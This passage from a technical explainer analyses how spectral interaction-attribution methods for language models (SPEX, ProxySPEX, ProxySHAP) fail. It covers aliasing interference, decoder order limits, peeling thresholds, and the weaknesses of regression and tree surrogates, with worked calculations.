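At b = 8, coefficients of 0.2 are safe, those of 0.1 are mostly usable, and those below about 0.04 are smaller than the typical interference. At b = 4, even a coefficient of 0.2 is barely larger than the interference. If a coefficient must be at least three standard deviations of the interference, the limit is 0.13 for b = 8 and 0.53 for b = 4. The coefficients outside the tail have a total energy of 0.5, so at most 28 of them can reach the limit for b = 8 and at most one can reach it for b = 4.

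The standard deviations in the table apply only once SPEX has found the large terms and subtracted them from their bins. Before SPEX has found anything, the other large coefficients interfere as well, and the standard deviation is higher, nearer 0.063 at b = 8 and 0.25 at b = 4.

In another respect they are pessimistic, because they describe a single measurement of a bin. Averaging over the shifts gives a better estimate of a coefficient's size once its set of features is known. But SPEX has to identify that set from the signs of the separate measurements, and the interference corrupts those signs.

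When the tail instead has a few medium-sized terms, most bins are almost clean and a few are badly wrong, although the average squared interference is the same.

Picking the fullest bins afterwards adds a bias, since a bin can be full partly because its interference happens to reinforce its largest coefficient. Yaroslavtsev and Zhou account for this selection by bounding the error over the worst possible choice of bins. They add up the energy in the s fullest bins beyond each bin's largest coefficient, and prove that on average it is at most √(2s/2^b) of the total energy. For 50 bins out of 256, the bound is 62.5%. In this example, 50 bins chosen in advance would contain tail energy equal to only about 10% of the total. Real spectra should do better than the worst-case bound, but the gap is a reason to distrust a coefficient supported only by one large bin.

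### Repeated queries and new masks

Noise and a tail look alike in a single bin, but averaging repeated queries reduces only the noise. Noise changes each time the model receives the same mask, so averaging r repeats divides its variance by r. The tail is part of the function, so it contributes the same amount to the output every time.

In the three-feature example, with both coefficients at 0.3, a thousand repeats of the four even masks still give 0.6. A different set of four masks, 000, 100, 010 and 110, always removes feature 3. Feature 1 then shares its bin with {1, 3}, whose coefficient is zero, so the bin contains the correct 0.3.

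For a larger case, suppose the tail energy and the noise variance are both 0.5, and that a researcher can afford eight times as many queries as one group of 256 masks needs. The figures are again an original calculation:

| Queries | Squared error from noise | Squared error from tail | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 masks, once each | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.063 |
| 256 masks, 8 times each | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 0.047 |
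| 2,048 masks (b = 11), once each | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.022 |

Repeating the masks removes most of the noise but doesn't reduce the interference from the tail. Using the same number of queries on new masks reduces both. Many scores, such as the log-probability of a fixed answer, barely change when the same mask is run twice, so the repeat test described in a later section will show almost no noise, even if the tail accounts for half the variance.

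Drawing a new random M at the same b changes which coefficients share a bin. In a four-feature example from Li and colleagues, coefficients of 4 and 1 fall into the same bin under one matrix and add up to 5. Under a second matrix the 1 has a bin to itself, and subtracting it from the 5 recovers the 4. This works because only four coefficients in the example are non-zero. With a dense tail, a new M replaces one enormous set of small terms with another of about the same total energy, so the error changes but does not go away. Averaging estimates from independent matrices reduces the error, because their interference is largely unrelated. Kang and colleagues use three matrices. For a coefficient that SPEX identifies under all three, averaging would lower the standard deviation from 0.044 to about 0.026, and reaching 0.01 would take about 20 matrices.

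## How the decoder reports false interactions, misses real ones and stops without warning

Each bin is a sum of a very large number of coefficients, and SPEX must identify which set of features, if any, dominates it. Its decoder can miss interactions in the model or report false ones, and with the published settings the first error is far more common. But a single missing term can create false interactions later, when the software converts the Fourier coefficients into other measures.

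### One pass through the decoder

Kang and colleagues use three random matrices with b = 8, which gives them 768 bins and three chances to find each coefficient. For an input of 37 to 92 features, they query each group of 256 masks once unchanged and once under each of 35 shifts.

These shifts are what identify k. A shift reverses the sign of F(k) if it flips an odd number of the features in k, and otherwise leaves it alone. If one coefficient dominates a bin, the bin's 36 measurements are therefore almost equal in size, and the pattern of their signs (the signature) depends on k. SPEX then works through the bins as follows:

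1. Read the signs. SPEX divides the 35 shifted measurements by the unshifted one and records which ratios are negative. A dense tail or query noise makes some of these signs wrong.
2. Decode the signs. An error-correcting code turns the 35 signs into a set of features k, or returns nothing. Wrong signs and high orders both use up the number of errors the code can correct.
3. Check the bin. The set must satisfy Mk = j, meaning that it belongs in the bin it came from. This removes most of the wrong sets that noise or a tail produces.
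4. Check the fit. The measurements must correlate with the signature of k above a threshold of 0.9. Interference makes the measurements uneven, so a small coefficient can fail here even when k is right.
5. Estimate and subtract. SPEX undoes the signs, averages the measurements to estimate F(k), and subtracts the estimate from k's bin under each of the three matrices. A wrong k therefore damages other bins.

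Removing a large term may leave a smaller one dominant, so SPEX returns to step 1 with the changed bins. This process, called peeling, ends when no remaining bin passes the checks.

When the set is right, the averaging in step 5 shrinks the interference from a tail with half of the variance from 0.044 to about 0.007. (The paper's pseudocode adds up the estimates from different matrices, while its text averages them. The text must be right, because adding would triple a coefficient found under all three.)

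### What the code can correct

The shifts come from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in digital communications. Normally a sender appends check bits to a message, and the receiver uses them to correct any bits that arrive damaged. In SPEX, the message is the n-bit string k and the 35 signs are its check bits. SPEX never receives the message, so it puts n zeros in its place. Each feature in k and each wrong sign then counts as one error.

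The code corrects up to t errors in total, which gives the condition that Kang and colleagues call Lemma A.1. SPEX recovers k if

(number of wrong signs) + (order of k) ≤ t

They set t = 5 because most of the large coefficients they saw involved fewer than five features. With this setting, the decoder tolerates four wrong signs out of 35 for a single word and none for a five-word interaction. The lemma gives no guarantee for a six-word interaction, and the published decoder can never return one, however large and clean its coefficient is, because a string with six ones differs from a string of zeros in six places and the decoder corrects at most five.

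The table gives the chance that one bin decodes to the right set if the interference is normally distributed and independent from one shift to the next. The first column of percentages is for interference of 0.044. The second is for 0.063, which applies if query noise is as large as the tail, or if SPEX has not yet subtracted any of the large terms.

| Coefficient | Order | Interference 0.044 | Interference 0.063 |
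|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 99% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 98% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 65% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 46% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 13% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.02% |

These figures include the unshifted measurement, which must also have the right sign. If its sign is wrong, all 35 ratios change sign and the code cannot correct them.

Two coefficients of the same size can thus have very different chances of being decoded. At 0.1, a single word is almost certain to decode, while a five-word interaction fails about a third of the time, so a list of recovered terms will make the model look lower-order than it is. Using three matrices reduces this gap, since SPEX needs to succeed under only one of them. The five-word term decodes at least once with probability 96% in the first column, but only 34% in the second.

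### The 0.9 threshold

A decoded set still has to pass the fit check, but the software cannot be using the published formula for it. The pseudocode divides the inner product of the signature and the measurements by the squared length of the measurements. For a perfectly clean bin, that equals 1/F(k). A coefficient of 0.1 would score 10, a coefficient of 2 would score 0.5 and fail, and every negative coefficient would fail. Yet Kang and colleagues publish explanations that contain negative interactions, such as one among four words in a trolley problem that GPT-4o mini answered wrongly.

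The likeliest intended formula is the ordinary correlation, which divides the absolute inner product by the lengths of both the signature and the measurements. It equals 1 for any clean bin. With interference of standard deviation s, it is about

|F(k)| / √(F(k)² + s²)

and exceeds 0.9 when |F(k)| is more than 2.06 times s. For s = 0.044, the smallest coefficient that passes is about 0.09, or 0.8% of the variance. If the software squares the correlation before comparing it with 0.9, the limit rises to 0.13, or 1.8% of the variance. Anyone who depends on small coefficients should look up which version their copy uses.

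For low orders, this threshold matters more than the code. A single-word coefficient of 0.05 decodes correctly in almost half of all bins, but its correlation is only about 0.75, so SPEX nearly always discards it. A coefficient of 0.1 has an expected correlation of 0.91, just above the threshold, and passes in roughly four bins out of five. At the higher interference of 0.063, a coefficient must be 0.13 for its expected correlation to reach the threshold, so most coefficients of 0.1 fail too.

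Discarding them is defensible because a lower threshold would let in more false sets, but it does the most harm when a model's behaviour comes from many modest effects. When half of the variance is in the tail, at most 60 coefficients can be as large as 0.09. If a score were built from 200 equal single-word effects, each with 0.25% of the variance, the decoder would miss practically all of them.

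### Soft decoding

Turning each measurement into a 0 or 1 discards information, because a ratio close to zero is much less reliable than a ratio close to one. Kang and colleagues therefore use a Chase decoder, a type of soft decoder. It ranks the possible sign patterns by how well they fit the measurements, tries them in order, and stops at the first one that decodes.

Soft decoding helps most with high-order terms. If a five-word coefficient of 0.1 has one wrong sign, the wrong measurement is probably one of those nearest zero, and flipping its sign gives the correct pattern. A coefficient of 0.05 has four or five wrong signs on average, so a short list of patterns is unlikely to include the right one, and the fit check would reject the result anyway. Soft decoding also cannot correct a wrong sign in the unshifted measurement.

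It also doesn't lift the order limit, at least in the pseudocode. The decoder varies only the 35 signs and keeps the n zeros, so a six-word set is still six errors away. However, shapiq, an open-source Python library that now includes SPEX, calls its order setting a "soft limit" and warns that the algorithm may return interactions of any order. That doesn't follow from the published method, so the library's decoder presumably differs from it. With either decoder, an empty list of six-word interactions is not evidence that the model has none.

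A large term that SPEX cannot decode also hides smaller ones, because it stays in its bin under all three matrices and swamps whatever else is there. If a function has 300 such terms, all of order 6 or more, they occupy about 69% of the bins under each matrix. A smaller low-order coefficient then falls in an occupied bin under all three matrices about a third of the time, and SPEX misses it even though it is well within the order limit.

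### Where false sets come from

When many signs are wrong, the nearest valid codeword may belong to a different set of features. With 92 features and 35 shifts, about 1 random sign pattern in 130 lies within five errors of some codeword, so hard decoding would return a set of features for about six of 768 bins that contain only interference. Each of these sets has a 1 in 256 chance (2^−b) of satisfying Mk = j by luck, so usually none does.

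Soft decoding tries more patterns, so it decodes more wrong sets. In the worst case, each of the 768 bins yields a wrong set, and on average three of these pass the bin check. This average is three for any b, because doubling the number of bins also halves the chance of passing. Three false sets matter more at b = 4, where a recovery has only 48 bins and a much shorter list of real terms.

The fit check removes most of the remaining false sets. When the interference comes from very many small terms, the 36 measurements vary in size like Gaussian noise. Even if a signature matches all their signs, its correlation with them is typically only about 0.8 and exceeds 0.9 well under 1% of the time. False sets should therefore be rare with the ordinary correlation and a threshold of 0.9. Lowering the threshold toward 0.8 to recover more terms would quickly remove this protection.

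A false set that gets through can also make SPEX miss real coefficients. Suppose SPEX adds a false term of size 0.1 and subtracts 0.1 times its signature from three bins. The first bin contained something that resembled the term, but the other two did not, so the subtraction adds an error of 0.1 to each of them. If one of those two bins holds a real coefficient of 0.1, its correlation drops to about 0.7 and it no longer passes.

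If the other two bins were nearly empty, the next pass can remove the false term. Both bins decode cleanly to the same false set with a coefficient of −0.1, and SPEX adds this to its estimate, which returns to zero. But the correction also restores the first bin to its original state, and that bin then decodes to the false set again. The pseudocode has no limit on the number of passes, so it would alternate forever between adding and removing the term. A real implementation has to stop at some point, and whether the false term is in the final list depends on which pass it stops after.

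### How one missing term creates false interactions

Few users look at Fourier coefficients directly. The software converts them into other measures, some of which combine many coefficients. The strength of the AND interaction over a set S, for example, is

(−2)^|S| × Σ F(T), summed over all T that contain S

Take a model with a single interaction, an AND over five words that adds 8 to the score. It has 32 Fourier coefficients, all of size 0.25. The coefficient over all five words is the hardest to decode, as it tolerates no wrong sign. Suppose SPEX recovers the other 31 exactly and misses that one:

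| Words in the AND | Number of such sets | True strength | Strength after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The surrogate contains 30 false interactions in place of the one real one. In the true spectrum, the coefficients of the larger sets cancel those of the smaller ones, but with one term missing the cancellation is incomplete. The surrogate still has an R² of 0.97 because only one of 31 equal non-constant coefficients is missing.

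A false Fourier term does similar harm. A false coefficient of 0.1 on a five-word term becomes a false AND of strength 3.2 and also creates weaker false ANDs over every smaller subset of the five words.

The Banzhaf interaction index is safer in this respect because its value for a set S, (−2)^|S| F(S), depends only on that set's Fourier coefficient. An error in the coefficient therefore affects no other set's value, though it is still multiplied by 32 at order 5. A user who sees a surprising interaction in another index can compare it with the same set's Fourier coefficient before trusting it.

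### When there are too many terms

Peeling can also fail on a function with no tail, no noise and only low-order terms if there are too many of them. SPEX can start only if some bins have a single dominant coefficient. Subtracting each coefficient it finds may leave another bin with only one, and the process continues until it has recovered every term or every remaining bin contains several.

The point at which it gets stuck is known from the theory of error-correcting codes on random graphs. Suppose all the coefficients are about the same size, so that a bin decodes only when a single one remains. Let λ be the average number of coefficients per bin, and let q be the chance that a coefficient is still unresolved, judged from its other two bins. Each of those bins is blocked if at least one other unresolved coefficient shares it, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−λq). Both must be blocked,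 so each round of peeling changes q to

(1 − e^(−λq))²

Starting from q = 1, repeated rounds reduce q to zero if λ is below about 2.46, but stop at a positive q if λ is above that. With 256 bins per matrix (b = 8), the limit is about 628 coefficients, or 0.82 per bin across all 768 bins. The limit falls to about 157 coefficients for b = 6 and 39 for b = 4.

| Equal coefficients in the function | Coefficients recovered at b = 8 |
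|---|---|
| 600 | nearly all |
| 700 | about 220 |
| 1,000 | about 70 |
| 2,000 | about 2 |

Once the number of terms in a function exceeds the limit, SPEX recovers fewer of them as the number grows. Someone who sees 70 interactions might conclude that the model is simple when it has 1,000 of equal importance.

Functions of this kind are easy to construct. Fifty ANDs of three words each have at most 350 coefficients, which is within the limit, but fifty ANDs of five words each can have 1,550, more than twice the limit. The change will be more gradual in real models than in the table, because their coefficients differ in size and a bin with one large and one small term can still decode. In a spectrum with a heavy tail, interference is the tighter constraint, because at most 60 coefficients can pass the fit check when the tail holds half of the variance.

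### The order limit is a choice

Fourier recovery does not require a limit on order. Scheibler and colleagues identify a set of any order with n − b shifts. In the simplest version, each shift flips one feature, and the sign of the measurement changes if that feature belongs to k. The bin number already gives b bits of information about k, so n − b shifts determine the rest. SPEX takes fewer shifts and uses the b bits for its check in step 3.

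For 92 features and b = 8, the Scheibler method needs 84 shifts. With three matrices, it uses 65,280 queries, compared with 27,648 for SPEX. The Scheibler method could recover a parity over all 92 words, which SPEX cannot.

The extra queries do not protect against errors, however. Every sign must be correct, so with interference of 0.044, a coefficient of 0.1 decodes in about 36% of bins at any order. SPEX decodes it in 99% of bins at order 1, 65% at order 5 and none at order 6. Scheibler and colleagues also test for a single term by requiring every ratio to be exactly 1 or −1, which even a slight tail makes impossible.

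Some methods handle noise without an order limit, but most need still more queries. *SPRIGHT*, by Li and colleagues, makes this approach robust to noise. Its query count grows in proportion to the number of coefficients times n in one version, and with n² in another. *Efficient Algorithm for Sparse Fourier Transform* (2025) extends the approach to features with more than two possible values. Its query count also grows with n when there is no noise, and with n² in the version that tolerates noise.

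The Goldreich–Levin search, which comes from cryptography and is covered in O'Donnell's textbook, instead splits all sets of features into those that contain feature 1 and those that do not. It estimates the spectral energy in each group, discards any group with too little energy to hold a large coefficient, splits the rest on feature 2, and continues through all n features. Parseval's identity limits how many groups can have much energy, and therefore how many the search must follow at once. The energy estimates come from pairs of masks that agree on every feature not yet considered.

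With high probability, this search finds every coefficient above a chosen size, regardless of its order or how dense the rest of the spectrum is. But it needs accurate energy estimates, because a coefficient of 0.1 has an energy of only 0.01. If the variance is 1, estimating a group's energy to within 0.0025 takes roughly 160,000 pairs of masks, and the search needs new pairs for each feature. For 92 features, that is about 30 million queries, around a thousand times as many as SPEX uses. At one second per query on one processor, the search would take almost a year.

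A limit of five is therefore a reasonable way to save queries if the strongest interactions involve few features. Raising the limit to t = 10 with 92 features would require at most 80 shifts and about 62,000 queries, and SPEX could then recover a five-word interaction despite five wrong signs.

### Why the earlier algorithm failed

Kang and colleagues report that SPEX's predecessor, the 2014 version of SPRIGHT, failed on every problem in their paper. They do not explain why, but the algorithm's assumptions suggest possible reasons.

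Li and colleagues prove that SPRIGHT recovers the exact spectrum, with a failure probability that shrinks to zero as the problem grows. The proof assumes that the non-zero coefficients belong to sets chosen uniformly at random from all 2^n subsets of the features, that they all have the same magnitude, and that the only disturbance is independent normal noise. With 92 features, nearly all sets chosen this way have around 46 members. But a language model's large coefficients mostly belong to sets of a few words, differ greatly in size, and are accompanied by many smaller coefficients.

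Many low-order sets also collide under simple matrices, such as those in Li and colleagues' worked example, which each select some of the features and ignore the others. If such a matrix selected eight of 92 words, the coefficients for the other 84 single words, and for every pair of those 84, would fall into the same bin as the constant. SPEX's fully random matrices spread these coefficients over all 256 bins.

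SPRIGHT failed on real models despite a proof that it works in noise, while SPEX works on many of them without a proof, so the theory is a limited guide to whether a decoder will work in practice.

### What the software reports

SPEX drops each bin that fails a check from its working list and finishes when that list is empty. It then returns the sets it found and their coefficients. The pseudocode has no separate outcome for a recovery that stopped early. SPEX therefore returns a short list of interactions both when it has found all 50 interactions in a function and when it has stalled on a function with 1,000 because too many of them share bins. The theorem of Scheibler and colleagues describes an earlier algorithm that either decodes all the non-zero coefficients or reports failure.

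SPEX could provide a warning without extra queries. When peeling stops, the bins still contain everything the recovered terms do not explain, but the published algorithm discards these residuals. Summing their squares over the 256 bins of one matrix and averaging over the shifts gives roughly the energy of the tail plus the variance of the query noise. Comparing that with the variance of the outputs would show how much of the function is missing.

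The number of recovered coefficients is a poor guide to whether SPEX has missed interactions. Kang and colleagues recovered an average of 370 coefficients for movie reviews of 8 to 15 words, but only 82 for reviews of more than 1,000 words. The model may use fewer interactions on long reviews, but R² also fell from 1.00 to 0.71, so at least part of the drop in coefficients comes from terms that SPEX missed.

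Neither of the two public implementations prints a measure of fit. The authors' own package, basics-lab's *Spectral Explainer* (2024), prints the index, the highest order, a baseline value, the query budget, the number of features and the top interactions. Its maintainers now recommend the version in shapiq, which prints much the same fields and a flag that marks the values as estimates whether the recovery is good or bad. By default, shapiq reports interactions only up to order 2, although its decoder looks for sets of up to about five features. A four-word interaction like the one in the trolley problem would not appear as such unless the user changed the setting.

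Each package's documentation contains an example that should have prompted a warning. The basics-lab example analyses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", and the score is the probability of positive sentiment. The printed baseline is −0.63, which for this index is the surrogate's value for the fully masked sentence. A probability cannot be negative, and six words have only 64 masks, so a correct recovery would reproduce every output. The printed numbers may come from an older version of the score, such as a logit. Otherwise, the surrogate is badly wrong, and users cannot tell from the output which is the case.

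A worked example in shapiq of the method from Kang and colleagues uses an artificial score with eight features. Each feature has a fixed weight, and the first two add 0.5 when both are present. The score for the full input is 0.95, and the default index should divide all of it among the features and pairs, but the printed values add up to 0.45. The pair has its correct value of 0.5, but the first two features have 0.15 and 0.05 instead of their weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Each is too low by 0.25, half of the pair's value, as if the library had subtracted the pair's share twice. The error appears to come from the conversion rather than the decoder, and the output again contains no warning.

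## How regression and tree surrogates fail on the same functions

A researcher can avoid the bins, codes and peeling of SPEX by drawing masks uniformly at random, querying the model on each and fitting a surrogate to the outputs. The tail still causes errors, but they spread over all the fitted terms instead of concentrating in particular bins. Choosing which terms to fit is the harder problem. LASSO involves too many candidate terms, and a decision tree has trouble finding an interaction unless smaller ones guide its splits toward it.

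### Omitted terms behave like noise

Suppose a researcher fits a list of p parities to N random masks by least squares. The model's output on each mask is the sum of the listed terms plus a remainder, which contains every term not on the list. The product of two different parities averages to zero over uniform masks, so the remainder is uncorrelated with everything on the list. Its variance is the tail energy E. In the regression it therefore acts like random error of variance E, even if the model is perfectly deterministic, and each fitted coefficient has a standard deviation of about

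√(E/(N − p))

Query noise adds its variance to E. For a short list, E = 0.5 and 9,216 masks (the number SPEX uses for one of its three matrices), the formula gives 0.007. SPEX reaches the same figure when it averages over its shifts. Random masks therefore measure a coefficient just as well once its set of features is known, and the advantage of structured masks is in finding that set.

All of this depends on drawing the masks uniformly. Thies and colleagues instead make every number of kept features equally likely, which produces many more inputs that are nearly intact. Under that scheme, the parity over one feature has correlation 1/3 with the parity over that feature and any two others. Omitting a three-feature interaction therefore biases the single-feature coefficients, and sampling more masks does not remove the bias.

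### LASSO over every term up to order d

Listing every possible term avoids missing one, but with 100 features the list grows by a factor of 20 to 50 with each extra order. The table assumes 5,000 masks and an omitted energy of 0.5, so the estimate for a set whose true coefficient is zero has a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Highest order | Candidate terms | False terms above 0.03 | Largest false term |
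|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 14 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 166,750 | 450 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 11,000 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 79 million | 214,000 | 0.057 |

(The omitted energy should shrink as the list grows, so the lower rows are somewhat pessimistic.)

When the sampled parities are nearly uncorrelated, the LASSO penalty works like a threshold. It sets every estimate smaller than the penalty to zero and shrinks the others by the size of the penalty. Excluding all false terms up to order 5 takes a penalty of about 0.057, which also deletes every real coefficient smaller than that and shrinks a real coefficient of 0.1 to 0.043. Whatever the penalty removes from real terms goes back into the remainder, so shrinking fifty of them by 0.057 each would add 0.16 to the omitted energy.

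Researchers usually choose the penalty by cross-validation, which selects for accurate predictions rather than for correct terms. At a penalty of 0.03, the 450 false terms up to order 3 are mostly tiny after shrinkage, and together they lower R² by less than 0.01. Cross-validation still favors a penalty this low because shrinking the real terms less improves predictions by more than that. A surrogate can therefore predict well and still contain hundreds of interactions that the model does not have.

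Long lists of parities are also impractical, because at order 5 the table for 5,000 masks takes about 400 gigabytes at one byte per entry. Butler and colleagues therefore use LASSO only with single features, as a baseline. The R² of such a fit cannot exceed the share of energy at order 1, so it levels off as they add masks. The fit also attributes interactions to single features. If a score rises by 8 only when two words are both present, the best single-word fit gives each word a weight of 4, although neither changes the score alone.

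Regression has one advantage over SPEX on dense functions. Any method that relies on finding a few large terms fails on the all-pairs score over 100 words, but the score has only 5,051 unknowns up to order 2. Without noise or higher-order terms, ordinary least squares on 20,000 masks recovers all of them exactly. The advantage shrinks quickly when higher-order terms are present. If pairs account for half of the variance and higher orders for the other half, regression reaches an R² of about 0.33 out of a possible 0.5 with 20,000 masks, and about zero with 10,000.

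### ProxySPEX step by step

ProxySPEX avoids listing candidates by letting decision trees choose the terms. Butler and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Query the model on uniform masks. They use between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n of them, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees. Each branching in a tree tests whether the mask keeps one particular feature, and each leaf holds a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors of the sum so far. Five-fold cross-validation chooses the depth (3, 5 or unlimited), the number of trees (500, 1,000 or 5,000) and the learning rate.
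3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients, typically about 200.
5. Optionally, fit the sizes of the kept coefficients again on the masked outputs, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

The third step is exact, easy to do by hand, and works upward from the leaves. At a split on feature i, it pairs each coefficient from the side where the mask removes i with the coefficient of the same set from the side where the mask keeps i. Their average is the new coefficient of that set, and half their difference is the coefficient of that set with i added.

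A tree for "Her acting never fails to impress" can branch on "never" and then on "fails". With "never" removed, the leaves are 4 and −4, so the constant is 0 and the coefficient for "fails" is 4. With "never" kept, the leaves are 0 and 4, so the constant is 2 and the coefficient is −2. Combining the two sides gives 1 for the constant, −1 for "never", 1 for "fails" and 3 for the pair, matching the direct calculation.

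A tree of depth 3 tests at most three features on any path to a leaf, and adding trees together cannot create an interaction above order 3. The cross-validation in step 2 can therefore impose an order limit the user never chose. The refit in step 5 cannot remove this limit, because it changes the coefficients but adds no new sets. The smallest option in the search has 500 trees, so the first four steps return a list of interactions even for a random function.

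### How hierarchical are the interactions?

Butler and colleagues justify the use of trees with a claim about language models, namely that large high-order coefficients usually come with large coefficients on their subsets. They measure this with the direct subset rate. Take the k largest coefficients. For each set S among them, delete one feature at a time and compute the share of the resulting sets that are also among the k largest. The direct subset rate is the average of these shares:

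DSR = (1/k) Σ_S (1/|S|) × (number of features i in S for which S without i is also in the top k)

The empty set counts as 1. If the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets score 1 and {1, 3} scores 1/2, because {1} is among the four sets and {3} is not. The rate is the average of these scores, 7/8.

On 20 inputs from sentiment analysis and image captioning, the rate stayed above 80% for every list length tested. A weaker measure, which requires only one chain of subsets leading up to S, was close to 100%. The strictest measure, which requires every subset of S to be on the list, fell somewhat as the lists grew.

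However, this result covers only spectra that SPEX can recover, because the coefficients came from SPEX, which Butler and colleagues ran until R² exceeded 0.9. It gives no information about inputs where SPEX fails. SPEX is also biased toward low orders. An isolated six-word interaction would have been evidence against the hierarchy, but the published decoder could not have returned one.

Single words also keep the rate high, because each one always scores 1 if the constant is on the list. If 120 of 200 coefficients belong to single words, the other 80 need to average only 50% for the overall rate to reach 80%. The finding is still reasonable evidence that hierarchy is common on inputs with sparse, low-order spectra, but it is weak evidence about anything else. It fits the AND functions described earlier, whose coefficients have the same size on every subset.

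### Why a tree gets no signal from a parity

A tree splits greedily, each time on the feature that most reduces the squared error. For the first split, the reduction from feature i is exactly F({i})², because splitting on i only separates the average output with i from the average output without it. In the review sentence, this reduction is 1 for either word, which is far less than the 9 units of energy in the pair but enough for the tree to make the first split. After the tree splits on "never", splitting on "fails" captures the interaction.

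In a pure parity over two features, keeping or removing either one leaves the average unchanged, so the first branching gains nothing. In general, at a point in the tree that lies below branchings on a set of features T, the reduction from feature i is

(Σ ±F(U ∪ {i}), summed over all U inside T)²

The coefficient of a five-word set can enter this sum only if the tree has already branched on the other four words. When the smaller sets also have coefficients, each branching leads to the next. Butler and colleagues cite a proof that greedy trees learn such "staircase" functions. If the smaller sets have no coefficients, the tree can branch on the first four words only by chance.

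With 100 words as features, the probability that four random splits along a path all use words from a given set of five is about 1.3 in a million. Five thousand trees of depth 5 contain 80,000 four-split paths, so the chance that at least one reaches the fifth word is roughly 10%. A pure pair is much easier to find because the first split uses one of its two words 2% of the time, so 500 trees give about ten opportunities to find the other.

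Trees also fail on the all-pairs score, even though its order is only 2. After the first split, splitting on any other word truly reduces the error by only about 0.0002. But each side of the first split has only about 2,500 masks, and chance differences among them produce apparent reductions of 0.0004 on average, so the tree mostly fits noise.

### The Synthetic Peak test

Butler and colleagues tested this weakness with two artificial functions. Synthetic Peak is a sum of ten parities, each over a random set of five features, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. It has no lower-order terms. The hierarchical function also starts from ten random five-feature sets, but gives a random coefficient to every subset of each set, for up to about 300 terms.

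Boosted trees did far better than LASSO, a random forest or a small neural network on the hierarchical function. They did badly on Synthetic Peak, even though it has only about one-thirtieth as many terms. The paper lists sparse functions without a hierarchy as a limitation of ProxySPEX.

Synthetic Peak should be easy for SPEX. Without noise, a five-feature coefficient decodes reliably, and ten terms are few enough to fit into 48 bins. With b = 4 and 36 groups of masks per matrix, SPEX would need about 1,700 queries.

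### Noisy parity from random masks

Noisy parities are also hard for methods other than tree surrogates. Without noise, a parity over any number of features is easy to learn from slightly more than n random masks, because each output gives one linear equation modulo 2 and elimination solves the system. With noise, elimination adds the errors together until the results are useless. The best known algorithms for the general problem date from 2003 and 2005, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026), and the earlier one takes 2^O(n/log n) masks and a similar amount of time. Cryptography has used the problem as a hardness assumption since the early 1990s (*Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, 2026). The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not obviously help, because the new satisfiability algorithms take 2^O(n log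 log n/√log n) time, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), which is slower than the 2003 algorithm.

If the parity involves only k features, every published algorithm takes time n^(ck) for some constant c, according to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024). Methods that use only averages over the data, as tree growing does, provably need on the order of n^k such averages, according to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025).

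These results assume that the masks are random and the researcher cannot choose them. A researcher who can choose them faces a much easier problem and can use the Goldreich–Levin search. LASSO and ProxySPEX lose that advantage when they are run on randomly drawn masks.

The limit is less serious at low orders, where the search is constrained mainly by computation rather than by model queries. With 100 features there are 75 million sets of five. Multiplying 5,000 stored outputs by the parity of each set and averaging takes about 400 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in minutes. On Synthetic Peak, this scan would find the 85% of coefficients above about 0.15, and subtracting those would expose most of the rest. The masks therefore contain enough information, and the failure on Synthetic Peak comes from the greedy trees. At order 20 there are 5 × 10^20 sets, too many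 to scan exhaustively.

### ProxySHAP and the residual correction

ProxySPEX reports only its trees' interactions, and ProxySHAP's correction tries to recover what the trees miss. The interaction indices that Thies and colleagues consider are linear, which means that the index of a sum is the sum of the indices. For any set S,

index of S in f = index of S in f̂ + index of S in (f − f̂)

ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly from the trees, using a method that stays fast for deep trees. It estimates the second part, the residual correction, from the trees' errors on the sampled masks. For the Banzhaf interaction index with uniform masks, it applies the exhaustive scan to these errors, averaging error times parity and multiplying the result by (−2)^|S|.

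The correction is unbiased if it uses fresh masks, but it is noisy and assigns a non-zero value to almost every set. Suppose the trees leave 0.1 of the variance unexplained and there are 5,000 masks. Each corrected Fourier coefficient then has a squared error of 0.00002. Over the 435 pairs of 30 features, these errors add up to 0.009, so the correction is worthwhile if much of the missing energy is in pairs. Over the 4,950 pairs of 100 features, they add up to 0.099, about as much as the trees left unexplained.

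For Shapley interactions, which weight masks differently, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of the correction is at most of order

(largest squared output) × n^(k−1) / N

for interactions of order k ≥ 2. They also show that the bound is tight. A constant function has no interactions, yet the estimate of its k-feature interactions has a variance of this size. To be useful, the correction needs many more than n^(k−1) masks. With 100 features, that means far more than 100 masks for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100 million for five-feature interactions.

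The paper's experiments on 32 tabular datasets roughly follow this pattern. For pairs, the correction helped with up to 90 features if there were enough masks. For triples, it made the estimates worse above 30 features even with many masks. The correction helped Banzhaf interactions less than their variance bound might suggest. For Banzhaf pairs, it stopped helping at around 35 features with 35,000 masks. The paper recommends the correction mainly below 30 features, and otherwise only when the number of masks is far above n^(k−1).

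ProxySHAP often beat ProxySPEX by orders of magnitude on the 54 datasets, but some of that lead comes from how Thies and colleagues ran ProxySPEX. They kept only enough coefficients to hold 95% of the trees' energy, and they used default tree settings, which ProxySPEX normally tunes. When they raised the cutoff toward 100%, ProxySPEX's results approached those of ProxySHAP.

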